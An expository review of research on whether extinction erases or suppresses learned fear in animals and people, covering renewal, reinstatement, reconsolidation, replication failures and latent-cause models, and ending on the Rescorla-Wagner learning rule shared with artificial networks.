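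Extinction often starts a day later. The experimenter plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the rat gradually freezes less. The next day the rat hears the tone again, and if it still freezes little, it has retained what it learned during extinction. Before the last test, the experimenter changes something, for instance by moving the rat to another box or letting several weeks pass. If the fear returns without further pairings of tone and shock, something from the first day must have survived.

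That conclusion needs two comparison groups. Rats that learned the fear but never had extinction show how much fear there was to recover. Rats that never had the tone paired with a shock show how much fear the change causes by itself, so they are the equivalent of the never-trained model.

A common variant omits the tone. The rat gets a shock in a box and later freezes when it returns there. To extinguish the fear, experimenters leave the rat in the box for a long time without shocking it.

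### Four signs that the memory survives

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. In 1983, Bouton and King paired a tone with a shock in one box, A, until the tone reliably frightened the rats. One group then underwent extinction in A, and another in B, a different box that the rats knew equally well. Finally, both groups heard the tone in A. The rats that had undergone extinction there still showed little fear, while those that had undergone it in B were strongly afraid again. Both groups had the same conditioning and the same final test, so the difference must come from where extinction took place.

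Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006) report in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* that fear also returns when rats learn it in one box, have it extinguished in a second, and are tested in a third, neutral box. It can even return in a new box when conditioning and extinction took place in the same box, though this form tends to be weaker and Bouton's laboratory twice failed to find it. Renewed fear is also weaker than the fear in rats that never had extinction.

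Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017) gave rats a shock in a box and, 24 hours later, put them back in it for 30 minutes without a shock. Freezing fell during those 30 minutes and was still low in a test the next day. Separate groups were then tested again in the box after 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. After 7 or 14 days, freezing was no higher than in the first test, but after 21 or 28 days it was clearly higher. Each group had only six to nine rats, so the exact time of the return is uncertain, but an experiment that stopped at two weeks would have missed it.

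In a second experiment by Haubrich and colleagues, rats that had conditioning but no extinction froze about as much four weeks later as they had at first. This suggests that fear of the box does not simply grow with time. However, these rats had also made three brief visits to the box in between, and the same visits kept fear from returning in rats that did have extinction.

Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal experiences the outcome alone, in this case a shock without the tone. In 1984, Bouton tested whether the shock simply makes rats jumpier in general by comparing two cues that they feared equally little. One had been frightening and was then partly extinguished, while the other had only been paired with a shock a few times. Further shocks in the test box raised fear of the partly extinguished cue but not of the other, whereas general jumpiness would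 have raised fear of both. Shocks in a different box did not have this effect.

Whether fear returns can also depend on the delay before the test. In an experiment that Bouton and colleagues describe, Morris and others extinguished rats' fear of a cue, shocked the rats in a second box and later put them back in that box without a shock. They then tested the rats with the cue in a third box. The fear returned when the test came 2 minutes after the visit to the second box, but not 24 hours after. It did not return after a visit to a safe box.

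However, reinstatement may have more than one cause. *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) found that fear also returned when rats received the extra shock in the extinction box and were tested elsewhere. Westbrook, one of its authors, suggests that during extinction a rat links the tone to the box it is in. If the rat then gets a shock in that box, the tone can remind it of the box, which in turn reminds it of the shock. If so, part of the returning fear comes from these new associations rather than from the original memory.

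Rapid reacquisition, also called savings, means relearning an extinguished response faster than it was first learned. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* (2019) describes it as the only one of the four signs that allows a direct comparison of the same shock's effect before and after extinction. In its first experiment, rats received shocks in a box on two days and then had either 2 or 12 extinction sessions. Both groups regained their fear quickly when the shocks resumed, so even 12 sessions had not returned the rats to their state before the first shocks.

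Fast relearning is weaker evidence without a comparison to first-time learning. In another experiment by Haubrich and colleagues, rats regained their fear after a single weak shock, but the experiment had no group learning the fear for the first time from such shocks. A history of shocks might also make a rat quicker to fear any place, regardless of what it remembers about this one, and the 2019 study was also designed to examine that possibility. The same difficulty arose with Blank Canvas Diffusion, which learned painters' styles easily without any earlier knowledge to recover.

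### The cue gains a second meaning

Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, explains all four signs with one idea. Conditioning teaches the rat that the tone means a shock, and extinction adds a second meaning, that no shock will come. The tone is then like an ambiguous word, and the rat uses the context to tell which meaning applies. When the context doesn't make this clear, as in a box the rat has never seen, the rat usually responds to the older meaning. This bias is plausibly useful, because ignoring a real danger can harm an animal far more than being frightened by a false alarm.

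Context includes much more than the box an animal is in. Bouton and colleagues describe rats whose fear was extinguished while they were on a tranquilliser and returned when they were no longer drugged. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019) write in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* that, in people, even having had caffeine can act as a context. They note that a patient who has lost the fear of public speaking in a therapist's office may feel it again at work.

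Bouton also counts time as a context, which makes spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal, because the rat hears the tone at a different time from extinction. Some independent evidence supports this view. A brief visual signal that accompanied extinction reduces spontaneous recovery if the rat sees it again just before the test, and a similar signal also reduces renewal. Changing the box and letting time pass together bring back more fear than either does alone.

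Another experiment, by Bouton and García-Gutiérrez, only partly fit the theory that time works as a context. When rats had received the cue every 4 minutes during extinction, their fear returned after a 16-minute wait. Rats that had received it every 16 minutes showed no recovery after another 16 minutes, as the theory predicts. But they showed none after a 4-minute wait either, although that interval was as unfamiliar to them as 16 minutes was to the first group. If time does work as a context, rats don't respond to all changes in it in the same way.

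Rapid reacquisition fits the account if recent events also count as context. During conditioning, one shock usually follows another, so the first new shock after extinction makes the situation resemble conditioning again. Bouton and others tested this idea in rats, using a cue that signalled food instead of a shock. They occasionally paired the cue with food during extinction, so that a recent pairing would be part of both conditioning and extinction. Rats relearned the response more slowly after this than after ordinary extinction. So the speed of relearning depends partly on which situation the first new pairing reminds the animal of, as well as on how much of the old memory survives.

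A simpler theory would do without a second meaning. Suppose that box B itself becomes a signal of safety and that its effect is added to the tone's:

$$\text{fear} = V_{\text{tone}} + V_{\text{box}}$$

Here $V$ is how strongly the tone or the box predicts a shock. If the tone keeps its strength of 1 and extinction gives box B a strength of −1, the rat is calm in B (1 − 1 = 0) but afraid in a box with a strength of 0 (1 + 0 = 1). Box B then works like the inhibitor in the small network described earlier.

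Bouton and colleagues review results that contradict two predictions of this theory. If it were right, B should have a calming effect that shows up in other tests, but fear can renew even when tests find no sign that B has become a safety signal or that A has become a danger signal. A box where the rat has had many shocks should also increase its fear of any cue, but such a box affects the response to a cue only if that cue has been through extinction. They conclude that the context selects between the cue's two meanings instead of adding to or subtracting from its effect.

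With a selector, a change of surroundings is enough to bring the fear back by switching from one memory to the other, and both memories can stay at full strength. A plain inhibitor would have to weaken or be absent before the fear could return.

### Cells that suppress the fear

If extinction creates a second memory, some brain cells should be active when a rat or mouse recalls it, and silencing them should bring the fear back. *Amygdala Reward Neurons Form and Store Fear Extinction Memory* (Zhang, Kim and Tonegawa, 2020) tested this in mice. The amygdala is a part of the brain essential to learned fear. Its basolateral region contains two main groups of excitatory cells, which differ in the genes they use. One group responds to unpleasant events such as shocks and the other to rewards such as water, and each can inhibit the other.

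All the mice received three shocks in a box on the first day. On the second day, one group underwent extinction, spending 45 minutes in the box without shocks, while a comparison group stayed in their home cages. When all the mice returned to the box on the third day, the extinction group froze much less and had fewer active fear cells and more active reward cells than the comparison group.

Zhang, Kim and Tonegawa then used genetically engineered viruses to tag the cells that were active while mice recalled the extinction, which let them control those cells with light. Most of these cells were reward cells. Switching them all off brought the fear back and released the fear cells from suppression. In other mice, which had learned the fear a second time, switching the tagged cells on made extinction faster. In a separate test on new mice, half of those with tagged extinction cells and two-thirds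 of those whose tagged cells had responded to water worked to turn the light on, as if it were a reward.

The silencing result is the most informative, because the fear returned without a new shock or a change of box. It corresponds to weakening the inhibitor in the small network. In *Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*, Zhang, Flick and colleagues (2025) later traced the activity of these reward cells to dopamine, a chemical messenger that also signals rewards in the brain.

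*Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* (2023), a review, describes single-cell recordings in which Herry and others found some cells in the amygdala that fired more to the cue after conditioning and others that fired more after extinction. When a change of context brought the fear back, which is called renewal, the balance between the two groups switched rapidly.

The hippocampus, a region involved in remembering places, seems to have a similar arrangement. In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019) tagged cells in one part of it, the dentate gyrus, that were active during conditioning ("fear cells") or during extinction ("extinction cells"). Extinction made the fear cells less active and activated the extinction cells, a second set. Silencing the extinction cells increased fear and stimulating them reduced it, while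 stimulating the fear cells increased it. When the fear recovered with time, the fear cells became more active and the extinction cells less active.

Lacagnina and colleagues propose that the extinction cells actively suppress the fear cells. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* (2021) offers another explanation, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suppresses the fear cells first. The hippocampal extinction cells would then arise as a by-product when the animal notices that the situation has become safe. Both explanations assume that the fear memory is still there and differ only in what suppresses it.

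A drug experiment by Haubrich and colleagues supports the same conclusion without tagging any cells. The researchers briefly returned rats to the box where they had been shocked, then gave some of them a drug that blocks protein production, which a recalled memory may need to persist. The drug made rats less afraid if they had not been through extinction and more afraid if they had. It had apparently damaged whichever memory was dominant. If extinction had only erased the fear, there would have been no extinction memory to damage, and the drug would have been unlikely to bring the fear back.

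None of this shows that the fear memory is as strong as it was before extinction. An animal could both form a new memory that suppresses the old one and lose part of the old one.

### Evidence that extinction can erase

Some of the evidence for erasure comes from synapses, the junctions where one brain cell passes signals to the next. Conditioning strengthens synapses in the lateral amygdala, where the brain is thought to link the tone to the shock, by adding receptors to them. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* (Bevilaqua, Rossato and colleagues, 2008) reports that extinction can reverse this increase in receptors, and cites evidence that an enzyme, calcineurin, may undo some of the chemical changes that first built the memory. Here extinction seems to act on the stored change itself, much as setting a weight in a model back to 0 would.

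Extinction soon after learning can also look like erasure in behaviour. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time since fear acquisition*, Myers and colleagues found moderate to strong renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery in rats that began extinction 24 to 72 hours after learning a fear, but little or none in rats that began within 10 minutes to an hour. The result is impressive because three of the four signs were weak or absent together. But a new memory takes hours to settle, so early extinction may stop a memory from forming fully without being able to remove an established one.

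Whether an extinguished fear returns seems to depend on age as well. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) reviews experiments on 18-day-old rats. Males and females learned to fear a cue equally well and lost the fear at the same rate during extinction. Afterwards the males showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery, while the females showed all three. Earlier studies of young males had led some researchers to conclude that extinction at this age erases the fear.

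One possible reason is that perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules that form around some brain cells as an animal matures, protect its memories. *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (2023) found that adult fear memories could be erased in mice that could not form normal nets. If the nets do protect memories, fears become hard for extinction to erase only once an animal matures.

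Another explanation is that young males may be unable to tie extinction to a place or time, and so apply it everywhere. A change of context would then not bring the fear back, even if the memory had survived. The hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which help adult animals tie extinction to a context, seem to play a smaller part in extinction at this age. However, when researchers temporarily switched off parts of the hippocampus during extinction, females still showed renewal and males still did not, which weakens this explanation too.

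The best evidence of erasure in adult animals may come from very prolonged extinction. Bevilaqua and colleagues describe a task in which rats learn to avoid a place where they have had a shock. After an unusually long extinction, the avoidance did not readily recover with time. To relearn it, the rats needed the hippocampus to switch on genes and make new proteins, as they would for something entirely new, which should not be necessary if extinction had only suppressed the memory.

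The study with 12 extinction sessions still found rapid relearning. Its results don't flatly contradict those of the avoidance experiments, because it used a different task and measured how fast rats relearned, while the avoidance experiments examined what relearning required in the brain. Together, the results suggest that extensive extinction doesn't always erase a fear.

Bevilaqua and colleagues do not call any of this proof, since a fragment of the memory, or a strongly inhibited copy, might remain somewhere in the brain. Dunsmoor and colleagues explain that such doubts are hard to settle because there is no known positive sign of erasure. Researchers infer erasure when fear fails to return, but stronger suppression could also prevent its return. People who study erased models are better placed to tell the two apart, because they can sometimes train a comparison model without the concept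 and can read all of the edited model's weights.

### Why many researchers accept a mixture

Mark Barad titled a 2006 commentary *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition? Why both, of course*, and Dunsmoor and colleagues reach a similar position. Extinguished fear rarely returns in full, and any fear that returns fades again quickly. Partial erasure would explain this, but so would suppression that has only partly worn off.

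Dunsmoor and colleagues also point out that a fear memory has several parts. A rat may remember what the tone sounded like, when the shock came and how unpleasant it was, and extinction could weaken the emotional part without affecting the rest. An experimenter who measures only freezing might then conclude that the whole memory is gone. The researchers think it possible that extinction erases some parts of a memory, inhibits others and leaves the rest unchanged.

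Research on old fears also suggests that the original memory can change. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reports that lasting relief from these fears depends on reactivating the original fear cells during treatment. If extinction only created a separate memory, there would be no obvious reason for this. But the review also stresses that lasting relief requires a strong set of extinction cells, so the evidence does not favor one mechanism over the other.

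Latent-cause models describe how one process could produce both. They treat the animal as guessing at causes it cannot observe. After conditioning, a rat has inferred one cause that produces tones followed by shocks. When a tone comes without a shock, either that cause has become less reliable or a new one is at work. The rat divides what it learns between these possibilities according to how likely each seems.

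In a simplified example, the old cause predicts a shock with strength 1, and a tone without a shock lowers that strength by 20% if the rat attributes the trial entirely to the old cause. For a rat that thinks the old cause 90% likely, the strength falls by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, to 0.82, so the rat loses part of its fear memory. For a rat that thinks the old cause only 10% likely, the strength falls by 0.02, to 0.98, and nearly all the learning goes into a new association between the tone and safety. This rat keeps almost all of its fear memory and will be afraid again whenever the old cause seems to be back.

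The models predict that an animal is more likely to infer a new cause after a large surprise. In ordinary extinction, the shock that always came with a tone suddenly stops. This is a large surprise, so much of the old memory should remain intact. A series of smaller surprises should change the old memory more. This could also explain why occasionally pairing the cue with food during extinction slowed later relearning, a result Bouton attributes to context. The slower relearning alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

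Extinction probably suppresses fears more than it erases them. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review of both learned fears and learned actions such as pressing a lever for food, concludes that extinction does not depend substantially on erasure. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* (Vaverková, Milton and Merlo, 2020) reports that the widely accepted explanation is that extinction creates a new inhibitory memory. The clearest signs of erasure come from very young animals, extinction that starts very soon after the fear is learned, and very long extinction training. In adult animals with an established fear and an ordinary course of extinction, suppression explains most of what researchers have observed.

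## Whether recalled memories can be rewritten

Ordinary extinction seems to leave most of an established fear in place, so some researchers have looked for a way to change the fear memory itself. They hope to use reconsolidation, the process by which a recalled memory becomes changeable for some hours and then stabilizes again. If recall does make a memory changeable, a drug or a new experience during those hours could alter the original memory instead of adding a second one beside it.

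### A drug given after a reminder

A new memory takes hours to settle, and brain cells have to make new proteins for it to last. Traditionally, scientists thought a memory settled only once. Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux tested that view in 2000 with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. They taught rats to fear a tone, played it again a day later as a reminder, and shortly afterwards injected the drug into the lateral and basal parts of the amygdala. In later tests the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the fear. The result was the same when the reminder came 14 days after learning, although the memory should have settled long before then.

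The argument depends mostly on the comparison groups. Rats that received anisomycin without a reminder stayed afraid, so the drug can't simply have damaged the amygdala or made rats less inclined to freeze. Rats that received the drug six hours after a reminder also stayed afraid, which suggests that the memory had stabilized again by then. These groups show that the reminder and its timing matter, but not that missing proteins caused the loss of fear, because anisomycin has other effects. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, mention evidence that it can kill cells and disturb chemical signalling.

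The basic effect was already known in 1968, when Misanin, Miller and Lewis found that an electroconvulsive shock to the brain reduced a day-old fear in rats, but only if they first reminded the rats of the cue. According to the review *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction*, later experiments found that anisomycin after a reminder also prevented spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Fear lost in this way therefore seemed less likely to return than fear lost through extinction.

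The drug evidence has since become less secure. Anisomycin isn't safe for people, so researchers often use propranolol, a beta-blocker, instead. Vaverková and colleagues list several successes with it but also several studies in which it had little or no effect. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of publication bias in research on fear of places, meaning that experiments were more likely to be published if they found memory loss after a reminder.

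### Extinction shortly after a reminder

In 2009, Marie Monfils, LeDoux and others tried the same idea without a drug. As Schaeffer (2021) describes in *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, rats learned to fear a tone after it was paired with a shock three times. To extinguish this fear, the experimenters then played every rat the tone 19 times without a shock, varying only the gap after the first tone. One group heard all 19 in a row. The other groups heard the remaining 18 after a gap of 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours.

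A month later, fear had returned in the rats that had no gap and in those with a gap of 6 or 24 hours, but not in those with a gap of 10 minutes or an hour. In further experiments with the one-hour gap, fear also did not return when the rats went back to the box where they had learned it, or after they received five shocks without the tone. Monfils and her colleagues concluded that the first tone had made the fear memory changeable, and that the other 18 had then changed it to record the tone as safe.

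They also tested relearning by pairing the tone with shocks again, this time including rats that had never experienced either. The rats with the one-hour gap acquired less fear than these untrained rats. If the procedure had simply deleted the memory, the two groups should have learned equally well. The treated rats must have kept something from their earlier training, probably the knowledge that the tone is usually harmless. This fits a rewritten memory, but it would also fit an unusually strong extinction memory that suppresses an intact fear memory.

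Auchter, Shumake and colleagues repeated the procedure in Monfils's laboratory in *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* (2017). They used 84 rats, many of them from lines bred to be good or poor at extinction. A reminder an hour before the rest of the extinction session reduced reinstatement. They had planned to average freezing over three test tones, but analysed only the first because responses differed systematically between tones. The result supports the effect, but the change of analysis makes the evidence weaker.

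The work drew wide attention in 2010, when Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported the same effect in people in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. Their 65 participants saw two coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of its appearances. Fear makes people sweat slightly, which raises the skin's electrical conductance, so the researchers measured fear as the difference between participants' skin conductance responses to the two squares. The next day, all participants had extinction training. As a reminder, 20 of them saw the shock square once 10 minutes beforehand, and 23 saw it 6 hours beforehand. The other 22 had no reminder.

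On the third day, fear returned in the 6-hour group and the group without a reminder, but not in the 10-minute group. About a year later, Schiller and colleagues brought back 19 of the participants and gave them four shocks without warning. Fear returned in the 11 people from the other two groups, which the researchers now combined, but not in the 8 from the 10-minute group. The difference between these two small groups was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction.

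A second experiment tested whether the effect was specific to the cue used as a reminder. Eighteen people learned to fear two squares, saw only one of them as a reminder, and then went through extinction training with both. After new shocks, they feared only the square that had not served as a reminder. If the procedure had a general calming effect, it would have reduced fear of both.

### The replications in people

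Other laboratories varied the procedure and got mixed results, so it was unclear whether the effect was unreliable or the variations had prevented it. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports a study that copied the critical conditions as closely as possible. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared a 10-minute reminder with no reminder, using 62 people in each group. This gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the average size found in earlier human studies.

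Both groups ended extinction with almost no fear. In each group, responses to the two squares differed by 0.01 on a scale adjusted to each person's reaction to the shock itself. The next day the difference was 0.22 in the group given a reminder and 0.17 in the group without one, so fear had returned in both, if anything slightly more in the group the reminder was supposed to protect. Four more shocks then raised the difference by 0.22 and 0.21, respectively. A second way of processing the recordings also showed fear returning in both groups.

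When they began collecting data, Chalkia and colleagues found a problem in the original study. Schiller and colleagues had sensibly left out people who failed to learn the fear or to lose it during extinction, because they had no extinguished fear to recover. But the rule in their article would have excluded far more people than they reported excluding. They supplied different criteria in 2017 and published a correction in 2018, which explained that they had judged the recordings by eye during data collection and analysis. Even under the corrected criteria, three people they kept should have been excluded and nine they excluded should have been kept. With about 20 people in each group, these 12 mismatches could affect the result.

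In the replication, Chalkia and colleagues tested 246 people and excluded 97 for not learning or not extinguishing the fear, even under the looser corrected criteria. The conclusion therefore applies only to people who readily learn and extinguish the fear in this task. The original study had the same limitation, so this limitation can't explain why their results differ.

An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, had more favorable results. Chalkia and colleagues report that this 2016 analysis, by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, found a small-to-moderate benefit in people. In animals, where the effect was first discovered, it found a large benefit for memories of rewards but no significant benefit for fear. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but a standard correction for that bias left the estimate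 unchanged.

Positive results have continued to appear. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports a long-term loss of fear in people that is consistent with reconsolidation, though it also acknowledges the failed replications. The effect in humans looks small or unreliable at best, and the 2010 experiment is no longer strong evidence by itself.

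Another finding casts doubt on reconsolidation as the explanation even where the procedure works. *Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* found that, in adolescent rats, a reminder after extinction also reduced the return of fear. That reminder came too late to open the memory for the extinction session to rewrite. Chalkia and colleagues point out that the reminder is itself an extinction trial, so the procedure amounts to extinction with one long pause after the first trial. The spacing of the trials might matter for reasons unrelated to reopening a memory.

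### Conditions for reopening a memory

Supporters of reconsolidation often explain failures by saying the reminder didn't make the memory changeable. They have proposed several conditions under which a reminder does.

The first is prediction error, a mismatch between what the animal expects and what happens. If a reminder goes exactly as expected, the memory needs no correction. Vaverková and colleagues describe a small trial with people who feared spiders. The participants believed they would have to pick up a tarantula, but the researchers stopped them just before they did. Propranolol then reduced their fear. In another set of cases, patients with post-traumatic stress disorder improved with propranolol only when the session had violated their expectations.

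A long reminder brings a different risk. A brief one seems to open the original memory to change, while a long one builds an extinction memory. Vaverková and colleagues call the range between them limbo, where drugs that normally impair memory affect neither. The right length also depends on the memory. In one experiment by Suzuki and others, 3 minutes back in the box was enough to open an ordinary fear of the box to change, but a stronger fear needed 10 minutes.

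Older memories are also harder to change. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, describe experiments by Johannes Gräff and others in which extinction after a reminder removed a one-day-old fear in mice but not a 30-day-old one. This may limit the method's use in treatment, since most people who seek treatment for a fear have had it for much longer than a day.

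Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, found a way around the limit on memory age in mice. Thirty days after the mice had learned to fear a tone, the researchers let some of them explore an unfamiliar open arena for 5 minutes, then two hours later gave them a reminder followed by extinction. Three other groups had only the arena, only the reminder or neither before extinction (nine or ten mice per group). The day after extinction training ended, all four groups froze little, and by about the same amount. A month later, fear had returned in every group except the one that had both the arena and the reminder.

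In separate experiments, combining the arena visit with the reminder also prevented renewal and reinstatement. Those experiments compared the combination only with ordinary extinction, so they don't show whether the arena, the reminder or both made the difference. Timing and novelty clearly mattered, though. Visiting the arena 2 or 3 hours before the reminder helped, but visiting it 1 or 4 hours before the reminder, or after extinction, did not. Visiting an arena the mice already knew didn't help either.

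Huang and colleagues conclude that the original fear memory was no longer intact, but their own explanation allows another interpretation. They suggest that a new place prompts the brain to make proteins that other learning can then use, and they cite earlier work in which novelty strengthened ordinary extinction. The arena might therefore have produced a stronger extinction memory without changing the fear memory. An extinction memory strong enough to withstand all three tests would have given the same results.

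Conditions like these are plausible, but they can also make the theory impossible to disprove. When a reminder makes a memory vulnerable, researchers say it reopened the memory, and when it doesn't, they can say some condition wasn't met. Vaverková and colleagues, who favour reconsolidation, acknowledge this problem and want a sign in the brain that would show independently whether a memory has become changeable.

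Direct tests of the conditions for rewriting a memory have also run into problems. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* repeated a study from the same laboratory that had found prediction error to be necessary. Participants experienced no prediction error, one or several during the reminder, and all of them then took propranolol. The group with one prediction error should have lost its fear, but there was no evidence that it did. The comparison groups hadn't clearly retained their fear either, so the experiment couldn't show whether prediction error is necessary. The age of the memory and the length of the reminder don't explain why Chalkia and colleagues' replication failed, because both matched the experiment that had worked.

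### Revising an old memory or opening a new one

Latent-cause theory gives a more principled account of when a memory should change. In this theory, an experience revises an old memory to the extent that the animal attributes both to the same hidden cause, and the rest of the learning goes into a new memory.

The earlier example of this theory took the animal's belief in the old cause as given. Gershman and colleagues derive it. Suppose that an animal considers only the old cause, which predicts a shock with strength $w$, and a new cause that predicts no shock. When the tone comes without a shock, a simplified version of their calculation gives the probability $q$ that the old cause is at work:

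$$q = \frac{p\,e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}}{p\,e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2} + (1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is how likely the old cause seemed before the trial, and $\sigma$ is how much random variation the animal expects in the outcome. The stronger the expectation of a shock, the more surprising its absence and the lower $q$. The old memory then changes by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, q\, w$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, values chosen only for illustration, a single tone without a shock has these effects:

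| Strength of expected shock, $w$ | Belief in the old cause, $q$ | Reduction in the old memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 6% | 0.02 |

An old memory changes most when the surprise is moderate, which Gershman and colleagues call a sweet spot. A small surprise leaves the animal little to correct, while after a very large one the animal concludes that something new is going on and stores the correction in a new memory. This would explain why strong fears resist change.

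In the full theory, $p$ depends on time because each earlier trial counts in favour of its own cause, with a weight of 1 divided by the time since that trial. Suppose an animal learns a fear on one day and undergoes extinction the next. One day after extinction, a fear trial has a weight of 1/2 and an extinction trial a weight of 1, so the extinction cause is favoured. Thirty days after extinction, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, so the animal has almost as much reason to expect the old cause as the new one, and fear returns without anyone doing anything to restore it.

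To explain the effect of a pause after the reminder, Gershman and colleagues assume that an animal keeps thinking about a trial after it ends. It judges which cause was at work, adjusts the memory, and then judges again using the adjusted memory. With the values above and a starting memory strength of 0.7, its belief in the old cause begins at 44%. One adjustment lowers the strength to 0.61 and raises the belief to 59%. A second lowers the strength to 0.50 and raises the belief to 72%. When the rest of extinction begins, the animal is ready to assign those trials to the old cause, so they weaken the old memory further.

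Without a pause between the reminder and the later trials, the animal has time for only one adjustment. After a very long pause, the two seem too far apart to share a cause, so the animal forms a new memory. The theory thus explains why a one-hour pause works better than no pause or a six-hour one.

Gershman and colleagues also offer reasons for some of the failures in animals. One unsuccessful study in mice waited 29 days before the reminder, and another study used a different room for the reminder and extinction. Both changes make the old cause seem less likely to be at work. Gershman and colleagues admit that neither study varied these features systematically, so the explanation still needs testing. In principle, it is easy to check their prediction that an animal that has to do another task during the pause should lose the benefit, because the task interrupts its thinking.

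The theory leaves a lot of room for adjustment. Its settings were chosen by hand to match the pattern of results rather than fitted to each experiment, and nobody has directly observed the thinking it assumes happens between trials. If the human effect turns out not to exist, the model's ability to reproduce it will count against the theory. The more general idea, that an experience can change an old memory only if the learner connects the two, doesn't depend on that effect.

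### What a lasting loss proves

Even if an animal's fear never returns after a reminder and a treatment, researchers disagree about what happened to the memory. Some think the treatment damaged it, while others think it is still stored but the animal can no longer retrieve it.

The main support for the storage reading comes from the comparison groups and from how long the loss lasts, since retrieval problems should ease with time or with a good enough cue. In *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, Fernández, Bavassi and colleagues (2016) tried to separate storage from retrieval problems more directly in people. Their participants learned pairs of nonsense syllables. The next day, only some were reminded of the pairs before everyone learned a list of invented words. On the third day, both groups recalled the syllables less well than before, so a test of the syllables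 alone couldn't distinguish the groups.

The researchers therefore looked at recall of the invented words. Recalling one set of material can temporarily block the recall of related material, so an intact memory of the syllables should interfere with recalling the words. The group without a reminder made more errors on the words than people who had never learned the syllables, but the group with a reminder showed no such interference. Fernández and colleagues infer that the group without a reminder still had the syllables stored but struggled to retrieve them, whereas the reminded group had lost them. The groups had only 13 members each, and the inference is indirect, since a memory that is stored but completely blocked might also fail to interfere.

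Other experiments suggest that the drug impairs retrieval rather than erasing the memory. In one that Gershman and colleagues describe, rats received anisomycin in the hippocampus after a reminder and showed little fear a day later, but the fear was back after six days. In another, rats received the drug right after conditioning, and those given it again just before the test showed fear after all. The memory may have been stored along with the unusual bodily state the drug caused, so that the rats needed to be in that state again to recall it.

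Neither experiment rules out partial damage to the memory. A weakened memory could become easier to retrieve over time, which is how Gershman and colleagues explain the six-day recovery. Alternatively, the tests could add new learning to what is left of the memory. The bodily-state explanation also doesn't easily account for cases in which a treatment after a reminder made a memory stronger.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that bypass the usual cues. In one reported in 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and others tagged the brain cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, then blocked protein production. The mice later showed little fear in the box, as one would expect if the memory had never settled. But when the researchers stimulated the tagged cells with light, the mice froze. The cells still held enough of the memory to produce fear, even though the box, its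 natural cue, could no longer bring it back.

The tagged cells lacked the strengthened synapses that normally accompany a lasting memory. Ryan and his colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections between cells stores the information, and that strong synapses help an animal retrieve it. Someone who favours the storage reading can reply that freezing is a crude measure, and that light may force a damaged circuit to produce a response without restoring everything the animal once knew. This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole memory survived, but the freezing is still evidence that some of it did.

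An experiment by Sadegh Nabavi and others, which Guo and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Rats learned to associate a shock with light stimulation of the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala. One pattern of stimulation then weakened the synapses there, and the fear disappeared. It returned when another pattern strengthened them. A researcher who examined the synapses after only the first step would have found the fear gone and the synaptic change behind it reversed, which looks very much like deletion.

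These results show that recovery tests can't prove a memory has been erased. Ryan's mice would have seemed to lack the memory in any test that relied on the box. An untried stimulus may still bring back a fear that didn't return in tests of renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Repeated failures to bring a memory back do make erasure more likely, especially when the tests differ widely.

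## Whether artificial networks extinguish and recover as animals do

Researchers can easily follow every connection in a small artificial network through extinction, which nobody can do for the connections that hold a rat's fear. A well-known theory of animal learning uses the same formula that trains such networks. Under that formula, extinction can delete an association completely or leave half of it in place, depending on what else is present when the cue appears.

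### A learning rule shared by animals and networks

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn only when something surprises them. In their model each cue has a weight $w_i$, which measures how strongly it predicts a shock, and the animal adds up the weights of all the cues it notices:

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if cue $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The outcome $y$ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if none does. Each weight then changes by

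$$\Delta w_i = \lambda\, x_i\,(y - \hat y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. A correct prediction changes nothing, and neither does a trial on which the cue is absent.

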